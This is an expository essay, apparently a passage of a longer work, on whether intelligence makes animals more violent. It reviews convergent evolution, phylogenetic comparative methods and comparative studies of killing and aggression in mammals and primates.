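A reference class is less helpful for intelligence, because the effect of intelligence on violence is still in dispute. If intelligence makes animals more violent, the average for all mammals will underestimate the violence of intelligent ones. If it has no effect, there is no reason to put intelligent animals in a separate class. Researchers therefore need to know the effect of intelligence to choose the right class, but the class was supposed to help them find that effect. Other evidence can partly solve this problem. Dog breeds differ in aggression without a matching difference in intelligence, which is some reason to compare species by what selection has favoured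 in them before comparing their intelligence.

### Laws that need no second example

Mariscal accepts that all known life is a single example, but he sees this as a reason to be cautious, not to give up. He explains why in a chapter of *The Impact of Discovering Life Beyond Earth* (2015), a collection edited by the historian Steven Dick.

His test excludes any justification that depends on accidents of Earth's history. He applies it to two claims that seem to hold for nearly all life on Earth. One is that organisms share the same genetic code, the rules by which cells translate genes into proteins. Francis Crick explained this by common ancestry. Once organisms depended on the code, almost any change would have damaged many proteins at once. Life with a separate origin could have a different code.

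The other claim is that heredity is digital, meaning that organisms store inherited information in discrete units, as text does. Mariscal imagines photocopying a poem, then copying each copy in turn, until the accumulated specks make it unreadable. Inheritance that worked this way would break down after enough generations, so any life that evolves for long should use discrete units, like letters. The argument uses no facts about Earth, so if it is sound, it applies to life anywhere, regardless of how many examples are known.

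Mariscal ranks justifications by how widely they apply. Logic and probability come at the top, followed by physics and chemistry, then the principles of evolution, and lower down the accidents of one planet's history. A claim applies only as widely as the narrowest justification it needs. For example, large predators are rare compared with the plants at the bottom of their food chain because energy is lost at each step. That explanation needs only thermodynamics and some ecology, so it should hold on other planets with food chains.

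Mariscal also responds to the zebra example. Mammals are a historical group, united only by common descent, so one species is a poor guide to the rest. A scientist who studied zebras could still learn why an animal that lives as they do benefits from good eyesight and legs of similar length, and could expect similar animals under similar pressures to evolve the same features. He says biologists should look for claims like "eggs must be spheroid" rather than "robins' eggs must be blue".

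Cleland could reply that people may be wrong about which facts are accidents, since someone who has seen only one kind of life may mistake a local fact for a principle of evolution. Mariscal accepts that some proposed laws will turn out to be wrong, but says this is true of every science.

### Whether aggression could be such a law

Competition for scarce resources is the most promising candidate for a general law. Organisms that reproduce can multiply, but any place they live has limited energy and space, so eventually there will be more of them than it can support. If they also meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, traits that help them get more of the scarce resources will spread. None of these steps relies on anything peculiar to Earth, so competition in this sense should occur wherever life evolves.

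Tierra, a simulation the ecologist Thomas Ray created in the early 1990s, provides some support. In it, small self-copying programs competed for processing power. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* describes, parasites evolved that used other programs' copying instructions to reproduce, which Ray had not expected. Defences against them then evolved, leading to an arms race. The programs shared no ancestor with any organism and had no biochemistry. However, they are not a fully independent example, because Ray designed their world with living things in mind. For this reason, Cleland doubts that artificial life can reveal much about truly unfamiliar kinds of life.

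Organisms can compete without aggression. Trees compete for light by growing taller, and bacteria can compete for sugar by dividing faster. Fighting is worthwhile only if an animal can take or defend the resource by force and the resource is worth the risk.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price expressed this trade-off in the hawk–dove game, which has the same structure as the snowdrift game when injuries are costly. Two animals want a resource worth V. A "hawk" fights for it, and a "dove" gives way to a hawk but shares with another dove. When two hawks meet, one wins the resource and the other suffers an injury that costs C. If C is greater than V, evolution leads to a stable mixture in which:

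share of hawks = V / C

If the resource adds 2 to an animal's fitness and an injury subtracts 10, a fifth of the animals will be hawks. If the resource adds 8, four-fifths will be. If it adds more than an injury subtracts, every animal will fight.

This result passes Mariscal's test because it follows from arithmetic and natural selection. It is a conditional law that predicts a great deal of fighting in some conditions and very little in others. It covers only creatures whose behaviour natural selection has shaped in contests of this kind.

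Intelligence does not appear in the formula, though it could change both quantities. Clever animals may find ways to store food, which raises V by giving their rivals more to steal. Or they may find ways to produce more food, which makes any one store less worth fighting over. Spears make a fight more dangerous for everyone, while the ability to plan an ambush makes it safer for the attacker. Which of these effects is larger depends on what a species has invented and how it lives, which are the kind of historical facts that Mariscal excludes from universal laws.

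## Whether convergent evolution supplies independent cases

If intelligence evolved several times on Earth, biologists could study what happened to each intelligent lineage, as well as reason from general principles. The strength of this evidence depends on how independently intelligence evolved in each lineage.

### Replaying the tape of life

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, Gould imagined rewinding "the tape of life" to the Cambrian period, about half a billion years ago, and letting it run again. Most of the main animal body plans date from that time, along with many strange forms that died out. Powell and Mariscal (2015) explain in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* that Gould thought no biologist could have picked the survivors in advance, because they were not obviously more complex, more specialised or more prominent than the losers. Later animals could only evolve from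 those survivors. Gould doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would appear again, even in a million replays.

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who studied the same Cambrian fossils, expects a replay to look more familiar. Dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs both descended from land animals and evolved flippers. American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* quotes his view that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." His 2010 paper *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* finds convergence among microbes too. Bacteria and archaea separately evolved a rotating motor for swimming, and the species in each group that live in extreme heat or salt show striking parallels. He suggests that microbes on other planets may therefore be somewhat predictable.

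Gould and Conway Morris disagree less than their slogans suggest. Gould accepted that physics limits the general form of organisms, but thought that history determines nearly all the details that interest biologists. Conway Morris accepted that chance affects the details, but called this trivial. Reviewing one of Conway Morris's books, the palaeontologist Michael Foote uses the example of *Conus*, a genus of venomous sea snails. A replay of evolution might not produce *Conus*, but it would probably produce predators that live on the sea floor.

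A claim about intelligence and conflict therefore needs a stated level of detail. Animals that solve varied problems might evolve repeatedly, but those that also make war on their neighbours must be rarer or equally common, because they have to meet an additional condition.

### Which repetitions count

Biologists who side with Conway Morris have compiled long lists of convergences. Powell and Mariscal accept that convergence can work as a natural experiment, in which researchers use natural differences instead of creating them in a laboratory. But they think the lists mix strong evidence with weak, and propose judging each convergence by its independence, scope and specificity.

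The origins of a trait are independent to the extent that they did not rely on the same inherited developmental machinery. *Anolis* lizards on different Caribbean islands separately evolved similar sets of body shapes, each suited to a particular habitat, and some biologists have cited them as evidence against Gould. But the lizards began with almost the same genes and developed in the same way, so their history may show only which shapes evolve easily in that kind of lizard. Powell and Mariscal call such cases "Gouldian repetition", because Gould's theory predicts them. A clear example is the loss of pelvic armour in sticklebacks from separate lakes, where mutations switched off the same gene.

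How widely we can generalize from convergent evolution depends on how common the necessary conditions are. Insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times, but this could happen only on a planet with ants. Vessels for carrying water have evolved far fewer times, but because water obeys the same physics everywhere, we can learn more about life in general from these cases.

Specificity is the amount of detail in a trait's description. "Insulation" is less specific than "blubber", and some form of insulation is easier to evolve than blubber in particular. Even Gould would expect a trait to recur if its description were vague enough.

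The image-forming eye does well on all these standards. Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera-like eyes with a lens and a retina, although their last common ancestor probably had no complex eyes. A gene called *Pax-6* triggers eye development in animals as different as vertebrates and insects, which might suggest that their eyes did not evolve independently. Powell and Mariscal reply that the gene does not determine the features that make the eyes alike. They still don't consider the case decisive, because the light-sensitive cell may have evolved only once.

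A few origins of intelligence in distant lineages would be better evidence than many origins among close relatives. But distance on the family tree is only a rough guide to independence, since distant relatives may use the same ancient genes.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Richard Lenski, a biologist at Michigan State University, has come closest to deliberately rerunning evolution. In 1988 he started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day his laboratory moved 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask containing glucose, and every 500 generations it froze samples that researchers could later revive. The experiment had passed 82,000 generations by 2025, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025).

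The twelve populations evolved alike in many ways. All came to grow faster and have larger cells. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a typical population's fitness rose by about 70 per cent over 50,000 generations, while two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few per cent.

The flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population began to eat it and grew so large that its flask turned cloudier. The other eleven populations have never evolved the ability to eat citrate when oxygen is present.

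Earlier mutations must have made the ability to eat citrate more likely to evolve. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes how researchers revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. If the ability was rare only because it required one very unlikely mutation, early and late samples should have been equally likely to evolve it. Instead, it reappeared only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later. The earlier mutations spread for other reasons, since they could not yet help the bacteria eat citrate.

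Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question the lesson about contingency. Both microbiologists had taken part in other experiments that produced citrate-eating *E. coli* by selecting directly for that ability. Blount and colleagues answer that the selection had to be prolonged and intense. Both points seem fair. *E. coli* could evolve the ability, but populations competing mainly for glucose seldom did. A trait can therefore be very useful once it exists and still be unlikely to evolve, which weakens the argument that human intelligence is too useful to have been an accident.

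Blount and colleagues also surveyed 51 laboratory studies. Populations with similar histories usually evolved in similar ways, but selection was less likely to make populations alike the longer they had been apart and the more their past environments had differed. Comparisons between wild species suggest the same. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks while the aye-aye uses gnawing teeth and a long, thin finger. So similar traits evolve repeatedly most often among close relatives, where Powell and Mariscal find such repetition least informative.

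### The animals that may count

Evidence about how often intelligence evolves has to come from animals, because bacteria cannot provide it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, among others, have used convergent evolution to study how hard intelligence is to evolve. The table lists the usual candidates for independent cases, with approximate dates.

| Lineage | Last ancestor shared with humans | Usual social life |
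|---|---|---|
| Other great apes | 6 to 7 million years ago for chimpanzees and bonobos, about 14 million for orangutans | Varies from large communities in chimpanzees to mostly solitary adults in orangutans |
| Whales and dolphins | About 90 million years ago | Groups, which may change daily in dolphins and last for life in some killer whales |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Families of related females, with adult males more loosely attached |
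| Crows and parrots | 320 to 340 million years ago | Long-lasting pairs, often within larger flocks |
| Octopuses | Roughly 600 million years ago | Mostly solitary |

Great apes use tools, and in one experiment they looked towards where a person with a false belief would search for a hidden object. But humans and other apes probably inherited much of their intelligence from the same ancestors, so apes add little to the number of independent cases. They are more useful for showing how much social life can vary among animals with similar minds. An adult male orangutan spends most of his time alone, whereas a male chimpanzee's prospects depend heavily on his allies.

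Whales and elephants are better candidates. The last ancestor they shared with humans was a small mammal with a small brain, so their large brains evolved separately from ours. Some bottlenose dolphins wear sponges to protect their snouts while they search the sea floor for fish. Asian elephants have learned to wait for a partner before pulling a rope that works only if both pull together. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution of higher forms of intelligence* (Arold, 2021) adds that whales, elephants, primates and raccoons separately evolved von Economo neurons, a type of brain cell that researchers have linked to complex social behaviour.

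The social lives of these mammals evolved less independently than their intelligence did. Mammal mothers feed their young milk, so all of these lineages began with a bond between mother and offspring. They also inherited similar hormones and the same general brain plan. If dolphins and elephants both have strong attachments, common ancestry may explain this just as well as intelligence does.

Birds are much more distantly related to humans. New Caledonian crows select tools that they will need later, and scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, act as if they remember what food they hid, where and when. Goffin's cockatoos, a species of parrot, can make tools. Arold notes that some birds with such abilities have brains that weigh less than 10 grams. Crows and parrots probably count as two cases, because their common ancestor also gave rise to thousands of small songbird species that show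 no comparable skill.

Specialists disagree about what some of these experiments prove. Barton and Barrett (2025) point out in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that behaviour can be consistent with planning or memory of the past without ruling out other explanations. Whether crows imagine their future needs is still disputed, but the dispute is more about how the birds solve the problem than whether they solve it.

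Octopuses are the most valuable case because they are the most distantly related to humans. The last ancestor the two shared was probably a small, worm-like animal with at most a very simple brain. Octopuses can open jars, and one species carries coconut shell halves across the sea floor to use as shelters. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm keeps exploring for a while.

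Octopuses also have little of the social life that other clever animals share. Most live for only a year or two, and a mother usually dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so her young learn nothing from her. Barton and Barrett cite research that found no correlation between brain size and sociality among cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid. Rivalry between groups (Alexander) and the exchange of favours (McNally and colleagues) may both help to explain human intelligence, but octopuses don't live in groups or exchange favours, so flexible problem-solving can apparently evolve without either.

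Octopuses sometimes eat one another, but cannibalism is poor evidence about intelligence because many squid and spiders do it too. In Jervis Bay in Australia, where shelter is scarce and octopuses live unusually close together, they evict one another from dens and throw silt at their neighbours. This suggests that how much octopuses fight depends partly on how often they meet.

None of these animals has built a technological civilisation. Arold thinks the physical obstacles cannot fully explain this, since other species have evolved tool use, social learning and elaborate communication. Arold proposes that human-like intelligence usually harms the animals that have it, through emotional and social side effects, so natural selection seldom keeps it. That is possible, but Arold also allows that the right combination of abilities may be rare. Only one species has the full combination, so it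 is very hard to tell these explanations apart.

### Whether intelligence is one trait

Counting these cases assumes that they are examples of the same thing, which Barton and Barrett doubt. They think comparative psychologists have borrowed from computing a picture of thinking as a central program, with the senses and muscles as attachments. In that picture, the same program could evolve in an ape, a crow or an octopus, and some species would have more of it than others. Some researchers call this quantity "general intelligence".

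Barton and Barrett argue that thinking cannot be separated from the body in this way. They mention a classic test in which a baby watches an adult hide a toy several times in one place and then in another. Young babies often keep reaching for the first place, and psychologists have taken this to mean that they lack a stable idea of the object. But a baby who fails can pass if an experimenter attaches weights to its arms or stands it upright. These changes should make no difference if the test measures only an idea in the baby's head. In another experiment, three primate species watched sleight-of-hand tricks, and how well they predicted the outcome depended on whether their own thumbs were opposable.

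The same difficulty arises inside the brain, where regions of the human cortex that process vision also take part in attention, memory and dealing with numbers, so there is no obvious line between seeing and thinking. Barton and Barrett compare brain size to engine size, which may predict a car's acceleration but explains little about how engines work or why they differ. They think the problem is worse for intelligence because, unlike acceleration, nobody can measure it directly.

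They do accept that behaviour converges. Animals that move about face some of the same problems, and several lineages have evolved complicated sequences of action to solve them. But they object to assuming that similar behaviour comes from similar mental processes.

If they are right, there is no single answer to how many times intelligence evolved. Biologists could count the origins of tool-making or of memory for hidden food and get different totals. Brain size would be a poor scale for comparing octopuses with elephants. Anyone claiming that intelligence leads to conflict would also have to specify which ability does so. Recognising individual rivals might well affect how animals fight, while remembering where food is hidden might not.

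Barton and Barrett's criticism would weaken some arguments more than others. Legg and Hutter define intelligence by what an agent achieves, so their definition allows very different mechanisms. Bats and birds fly differently, but both can reach an island. Likewise, if planning an ambush makes an attack safer, it should do so whatever kind of brain makes the plan. The criticism would do more damage to the idea that some shared feature of intelligent brains makes their owners ambitious or kind, because there may be no such feature.

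Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, see more convergence. They observe that bird and mammal brains have been evolving separately for 340 million years and have very different structures, yet do not produce radically different minds. They suspect that mathematical constraints lead brains to the same solutions. But their examples of shared abilities are learning by association, avoiding predators and making decisions, which they say even organisms without neurons may have. Abilities that widespread may be much older than birds and mammals, in which case they are not good evidence that intelligence evolved twice.

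### Why twenty species may be one case

Even when everyone agrees on what to measure, a large number of species may provide very little evidence. Suppose a biologist finds that ten large-brained species are all violent and ten small-brained species are all peaceful. It is a common mistake to assume that such a result is strong evidence just because it covers many species.

An exact test asks how often chance alone would produce such a perfect match. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the twenty species are violent, and only one of them picks out exactly the ten with large brains. If every choice were equally likely, the probability would be:

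p = 1 / 184,756 ≈ 0.000005

Species that inherit their traits from a common ancestor are not independent cases. Suppose that ten large-brained species are violent and ten small-brained species are not, and that each group forms its own branch of the family tree. A single ancestor of the large-brained branch may have evolved a larger brain and, for some unrelated reason, become more violent. Its descendants then inherited both traits. Each trait would have changed only once, so the ten violent species would count as one case, even though the pattern would be overwhelming evidence by the usual standards of statistics.

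The result is very different if the calculation counts evolutionary changes instead of species. If each trait changed once, on the long branches that separate the two groups, only two patterns are possible: either the large-brained group is the violent one, or the small-brained group is. If the traits are unrelated and both patterns are equally likely, the first has a probability of 1/2, so observing it provides little evidence that the traits are linked.

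The biologist Joseph Felsenstein's *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985) made this problem famous. In its "worst case", 40 species belong to two groups of 20 close relatives. Felsenstein simulated two traits that evolved independently of each other, and a standard test found a significant relationship between them across all 40 species but none within either group. He calculated that the 40 species provided closer to 3 independent observations than 40. Sampling the species at random would not help, because the sample would still come from the same two groups.

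His solution was to compare differences that arose separately. If two sister species differ in brain size, the difference must have evolved since they split, so it is independent of a difference that evolved between two other sister species. The biologist calculates the difference for each pair and adjusts it for the time the pair has had to diverge, then replaces the pair with an estimate of its ancestor and repeats the process down the tree. Eight species provide seven comparisons. In the invented example, twenty species provide nineteen, but eighteen of them show no difference in either trait, so all the evidence comes from the one comparison between the two branches.

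Felsenstein's method assumes that traits drift gradually. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, show that it can fail when traits change suddenly. They simulated two unrelated traits that both jumped on the same branch, and the larger the jump, the more often the method produced a significant relationship. They recommend comparing the hypothesis that one trait affects the other with the alternative that a one-off event changed both. The growth of the human brain may have been an event of this kind, since much else about the human lineage changed too.

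Felsenstein allowed an exception for traits that respond almost at once to present conditions, because relatives will not resemble each other in such traits merely through inheritance. Aggression may come closer to this exception than brain size does, since dog breeders have changed it quickly. Even then, two traits might be correlated only because both respond to the same conditions, such as scattered food or crowded territory.

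### Ability and temperament

The animals in the table are reasonably good evidence that problem-solving ability has evolved more than once. A separate question is whether temperament (how readily an animal fights, seeks rank or helps others) also converges.

Arold comes close to claiming that both converge, listing altruism, envy, grief and compassion as well as skill with numbers among the traits that elephants, whales and some birds evolved independently of apes. Observers have to infer such feelings from behaviour, which is harder than checking whether an animal can count. These animals also tend to live in groups and care for their young for a long time. An animal can hardly grieve without an attachment, so social life may explain the resemblance better than intelligence does. The octopus could help separate the two explanations because it is clever but not very social.

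Temperament varies within lineages, which counts against strong convergence. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans have similar abilities but differ greatly in how they treat members of their own species. If intelligence pushes every lineage towards the same temperament, its effect must be weak enough for other influences to overcome.

A proper test would compare each intelligent lineage with less intelligent relatives that have a similar diet and live in groups of similar size. Biologists would have to measure aggression or cooperation the same way in every species and find out whether it changed after the lineage's intelligence increased. Nobody appears to have done this for all the lineages in the table. It would be especially difficult for elephants, since their closest living relatives are manatees and hyraxes, which live very differently.

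Suppose biologists could determine whether six lineages became more or less aggressive as they became more intelligent: great apes including humans, whales and dolphins, elephants, crows, parrots and octopuses. If intelligence had no effect, each lineage would be equally likely to have become more or less aggressive. The probability that all six became more aggressive would be 1/64, or about 0.016, so that result would be fairly good evidence of convergence. If only five did, chance would remain a plausible explanation, because the probability of five or more is 7/64, or about 0.11. The real evidence would be weaker because the three mammal lineages are not fully independent.

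With six lineages, biologists could therefore detect a strong tendency but would probably miss a moderate one. To settle the matter, they would need many more separate increases in ability, including smaller ones such as those Arold thinks occurred in capuchin monkeys. If aggression usually rose after these increases, across distantly related lineages with different social lives, that would show that temperament converges. If it rose about as often as it fell, any general effect of intelligence on aggression would have to be small. Researchers have already compiled rates of killing for many mammals, though killing is only one part of temperament.

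## What comparisons between species show about intelligence and violence

Biologists have compared fighting and killing across many mammal species, but most of these comparisons either use brain size as a proxy for intelligence or leave intelligence out.

### Killing across mammals

Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, collected the causes of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species, about a fifth of the total. For each species, they calculated the percentage of deaths that its own members caused. They counted deaths from infanticide, cannibalism and fights between males or between groups, but also less deliberate ones, such as those of young animals whose mothers had abandoned them. For humans, they counted deaths from war, murder, execution and infanticide.

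Biologists have recorded killing in almost 40 per cent of the species, but the true share is probably higher because they lack information about many mammals. The mammal average of 0.3 per cent of deaths comes from these records. Its standard error is 0.19, so the true figure could plausibly be half as large or nearly twice as large.

Killing was frequent among primates and uncommon among whales, bats and rabbits. Primates and whales both include species with very large brains, so brain size alone does not explain the pattern. Biologists see little of what whales and dolphins do underwater, so they may have missed many killings. They have found dolphin calves that adult dolphins had apparently battered to death. But unless such deaths are far more common than recorded, whales show that a lineage can evolve large brains without much killing.

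Two other traits did predict killing. Rates were higher in social species than in solitary ones, and higher in territorial species than in non-territorial ones. This makes sense because social animals meet each other more often and territorial ones have something to fight over. Gómez and colleagues did not include intelligence in their analysis, so citing it as evidence that clever animals are violent goes beyond what they tested.

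Related species also tended to have similar rates. Gómez and colleagues measured this similarity, called phylogenetic signal, with a number, λ, which is 0 if relatives are no more alike than other species and 1 if they are as alike as they would be if the trait had drifted gradually down the family tree. For killing, λ was about 0.6. The 1,024 species therefore provide far fewer than 1,024 independent cases (Felsenstein's problem), and the team's statistics allow for this. A value well below 1 also means close relatives can differ a good deal.

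The way they measured killing could create a false link with intelligence, because it depends on how long animals live. If an animal's risks stay the same from year to year:

share of deaths due to killing = yearly risk of dying that way × average lifespan

Suppose that mice and apes both have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being killed by a member of their own species. If the mice live for one year on average and the apes for 20, these killings will account for 0.1 per cent of deaths among the mice and 2 per cent among the apes. Large-brained mammals tend to live longer than small-brained ones, so they could appear much more violent by this measure even if they kill no more often in a given year.

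Gómez and colleagues estimated a rate for humans by leaving humans out of the data and predicting the figure from our place in the family tree. They got 1.9 per cent when they ignored social life and territory and 2.1 per cent when they included them, which gives the average of 2 per cent. The published margin of error of 0.02 percentage points applies only to the average of many runs of the model. A single species can differ from its relatives by much more.

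The same method gave rates of about 2.3 per cent for ancestors around the origin of primates and 1.8 per cent for the ancestor of the apes. If these estimates are right, our lineage was already violent tens of millions of years before any member had a brain like ours. The estimates come from living species, though, because hardly any fossils show how early primates died.

### Violence in human history

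Gómez and colleagues also compared their prediction with records from about 600 human populations, the oldest from around 50,000 years ago. Rates of killing in prehistory were close to the prediction. They were higher in most later periods up to the Middle Ages and then fell markedly over the last 500 years.

Violence also varied with the type of society. Prehistoric bands and tribes were about as violent as predicted, while chiefdoms were more violent and states less so. Present-day bands and tribes also had high rates of violence, perhaps because researchers have better records of their deaths, or because these groups live at higher densities or have had violent contact with colonial societies.

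These comparisons are rough because many fatal wounds leave no mark on a skeleton, and archaeologists who dig up a battlefield find an unusual number of violent deaths. Rates also varied widely within each period. But intelligence does not easily explain the overall pattern, because human brains changed little over this time while rates of killing rose and fell. Gómez and colleagues think political organisation was more important, since states suppress violence by reserving the legitimate use of force for themselves.

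A society's accumulated knowledge, which has grown enormously, could be counted as part of its intelligence. By that measure, people in the most intelligent societies are the least likely to die by violence. But only those societies have built nuclear weapons, and a record of past deaths cannot measure the danger these weapons pose.

### Different kinds of aggression

Gómez and colleagues combined every kind of killing into one figure. *Origins of violence* (Majolo, Wakes and Ruta, 2026) examined five categories of aggression separately in 100 group-living primate species, including humans, using only wild groups that people do not feed. The categories were mild aggression within and between groups, the killing of adults within and between groups, and infanticide. Mild aggression includes threats, chases and bites that do not endanger life.

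The table shows the percentage of species in which observers had recorded each kind of killing.

| Kind of killing | By either sex | By males | By females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults of another group | 22% | 22% | 9% |
| Adults of the same group | 19% | 17% | 5% |
| Infants | 65% | 61% | 16% |

Infanticide may be more common because it is safer, since an infant can hardly fight back. Primatologists have also studied it more systematically.

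Majolo and colleagues then estimated how far these kinds of aggression had evolved together. The three lethal kinds were moderately correlated, at 0.44 to 0.52. When the team also allowed for group size, diet and other features of each species, the correlations were 0.31 to 0.51. Mild aggression was only weakly linked to killing.

However, the weak links are uncertain. The correlation between mild aggression towards other groups and the killing of their adults could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.55, so a moderate link is still possible. Results for different kinds of killing also vary between studies. Majolo and colleagues report that a 2021 study of mammals by Gómez and two co-authors found a link between infanticide and the killing of adults among females but not among males. In the primates, the link was clearer among males.

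Majolo and colleagues could record only whether killing had ever happened in a species, because few studies give rates. A species with one known killing therefore counts the same as one that kills every year, which makes well-studied species look more lethal. If biologists watch a group for N years and see no killing, the highest rate reasonably consistent with their observations is about 3/N killings a year. After ten years without an observed killing, the group could still average one every three or four years. Majolo and colleagues found killings of adults in seven species that the 2021 study had listed as having none.

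Biologists have watched wild chimpanzees for more than 60 years, partly because they are intelligent and closely related to us. Intelligent species may therefore have more recorded killings simply because people have watched them more.

Majolo and colleagues suggest one way intelligence could make killing easier. An adult victim can fight back, so attackers benefit from cooperating, choosing a good place for an ambush and bringing enough companions to outnumber the victim. This resembles Wrangham's proactive aggression. But they think that other primates, except perhaps chimpanzees, mostly kill adults without planning, for example when a group happens to find a neighbour alone.

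They did not measure intelligence, so they could not test this idea. *Socioecology, but not cognition, predicts male coalitions across primates* (2014) tested a related idea in 86 groups from 38 species and found no link between cognitive ability and how often males formed coalitions. Primates apparently do not need unusual intelligence to gang up on a rival, though planning an ambush may require more.

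### Larger brains and more conflict

Two studies address the question more directly by comparing brain size with competition, and they seem to reach opposite conclusions. Cowl and Shultz (2017), in *Large brains and groups associated with high rates of agonism in primates*, studied conflict between adult females in 45 wild populations of 23 species. "Agonism" includes threats and attacks, but also submission and giving way to another animal. Rates of agonism ranged from about one event every 110 hours to almost three an hour in one population of chacma baboons.

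Cowl and Shultz found that females in larger-brained species had more conflicts. They had predicted fewer, presumably because clever animals should be better at managing conflict. Conflict also increased with group size, but brain size still predicted it after they controlled for group size. Together, the two factors accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation.

Females in larger groups had more conflicts overall but fewer with each companion. In an invented example, a female with 9 companions has 0.9 conflicts an hour, or 0.1 with each companion. With 39 companions and 1.95 conflicts an hour, she would be in conflict more than twice as often overall, but half as often with each companion.

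The University of Manchester, where Cowl and Shultz worked, announced these results under the headline *Bigger brains help social primates to make up after a fight*. This is compatible with the paper's title, although it sounds like the reverse. Cowl and Shultz think that living in large groups brings more conflict, and that primates evolved larger brains to cope with it. Large-brained species could then fight more but also have better ways of dealing with fights.

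Cowl and Shultz studied fights but did not record whether the animals made up afterwards. They recorded whether each species formed coalitions, deceived others, acted collectively or policed fights (when a bystander steps in to stop one), but none of these significantly predicted the overall rate of conflict. They suggest that large brains may reduce conflict between each pair of animals, but they found no significant relationship between brain size and conflict per pair.

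The main result may partly reflect differences in body size. One of Cowl and Shultz's two measures was total brain volume, and larger animals generally have larger brains. They tested brain and body size together, but that model is missing from their main results, which list only models in which every factor was significant. Their other measure, the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain, gave a similar result, but they had it for only about half as many populations.

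Even a well-established correlation between brain size and conflict would not show that large brains cause conflict, because conflict may have favoured larger brains. Cowl and Shultz proposed this explanation, and Alexander proposed much the same for humans.

### Larger brains and less competition

*Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Brain Size in Primates* (Schillaci, 2006) found that, among 30 primate species, those with larger brains for their body size tended to have less competition between males for mates. Schillaci estimated competition from the difference in weight between the sexes, because large males tend to evolve where males fight over females. After allowing for shared ancestry, the correlation was about −0.4, so competition accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in relative brain size. Monogamous species had the largest brains relative to body size.

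Including humans in the data strongly affected these results. In one analysis, the link was statistically significant with humans included (p = 0.013) but not without them (p = 0.060). Schillaci also classified humans as monogamous, along with gibbons and owl monkeys, although many human societies have allowed men to have several wives.

Schillaci also calculated relative brain size by comparing brain weights averaged across both sexes with the body weights of males alone. If two species had identical females, but males were twice as heavy in the second, the second species would seem to have a smaller brain for its size unless its males also had much larger brains. Some of the link between heavy males and small brains may therefore come from the calculation itself.

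The table compares the two studies.

| | Cowl and Shultz | Schillaci |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 23 species | 30 species |
| Measure of competition | Conflicts per hour between females | Male weight relative to female weight |
| Measure of brain size | Total volume, and neocortex relative to the rest of the brain | Brain weight relative to male body weight |
| Larger brains went with | More conflict | Less competition |

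Both results could be correct, because they concern different sexes and different kinds of competition. Neither study measured killing, and the proxies they used may be poor guides to it. Male gorillas are about twice as heavy as females, while male chimpanzees are only slightly heavier, so gorillas are more competitive by Schillaci's measure. That measure does not account for male chimpanzees' ability to kill in groups.

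Brain size may also have evolved for reasons that have little to do with conflict. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, found that primates' diet predicts their brain size better than their social life does. Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, note that recent studies contradict each other on whether social or ecological factors are critical. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, argue that sound evidence supports every main explanation.

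Diet probably does not explain Cowl and Shultz's finding that large-brained primates have more conflict. Fruit-eaters might have larger brains, and they might also fight more because a monkey can defend a fruit tree more easily than leaves that grow everywhere. But Wheeler, Scarry and Koenig (2013), in *Rates of agonism among female primates*, found that diet was a weak predictor of conflict between females, and Cowl and Shultz used much of the same data.

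### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Comparing closely related species avoids some of these problems. Chimpanzees and bonobos separated less than two million years ago and have brains of similar size, so a large difference in violence between them is unlikely to come from a difference in intelligence.

Biologists have long described chimpanzees as violent and bonobos as peaceful, and Wrangham's account of bonobos relies on this contrast. In *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) compared the two species in European zoos. Observers recorded 3,243 aggressive acts among 101 chimpanzees in nine groups and 88 bonobos in 13 groups.

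Neither species was clearly more aggressive, either overall or in contact aggression such as hitting and biting. The evidence that they are equally aggressive is only weak to moderate. For aggression overall, the data were about three to seven times as probable if the species did not differ as if they did, depending on the choice of prior.

Chimpanzees and bonobos differed more in who attacked whom. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than females, while male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive. Female bonobos were more aggressive towards males than female chimpanzees were. Aggression also varied widely between groups of the same species. Bonobos made up two of the three most aggressive groups and two of the three least aggressive.

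Bryon and colleagues point out that studies of wild apes also give mixed results. Male bonobos at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), were about three times as aggressive as male chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania. But male chimpanzees at Kalinzu, in Uganda, had more contact aggression than male bonobos at Wamba, also in the DRC. Which species appears more aggressive can therefore depend on which sites researchers compare.

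Zoo apes never meet a neighbouring group, so this comparison could not measure violence between groups, which is what chimpanzees are best known for. Wild chimpanzees sometimes kill adults and infants, both from their own group and from others. Nobody has clearly documented bonobos killing adults or infants of their own species.

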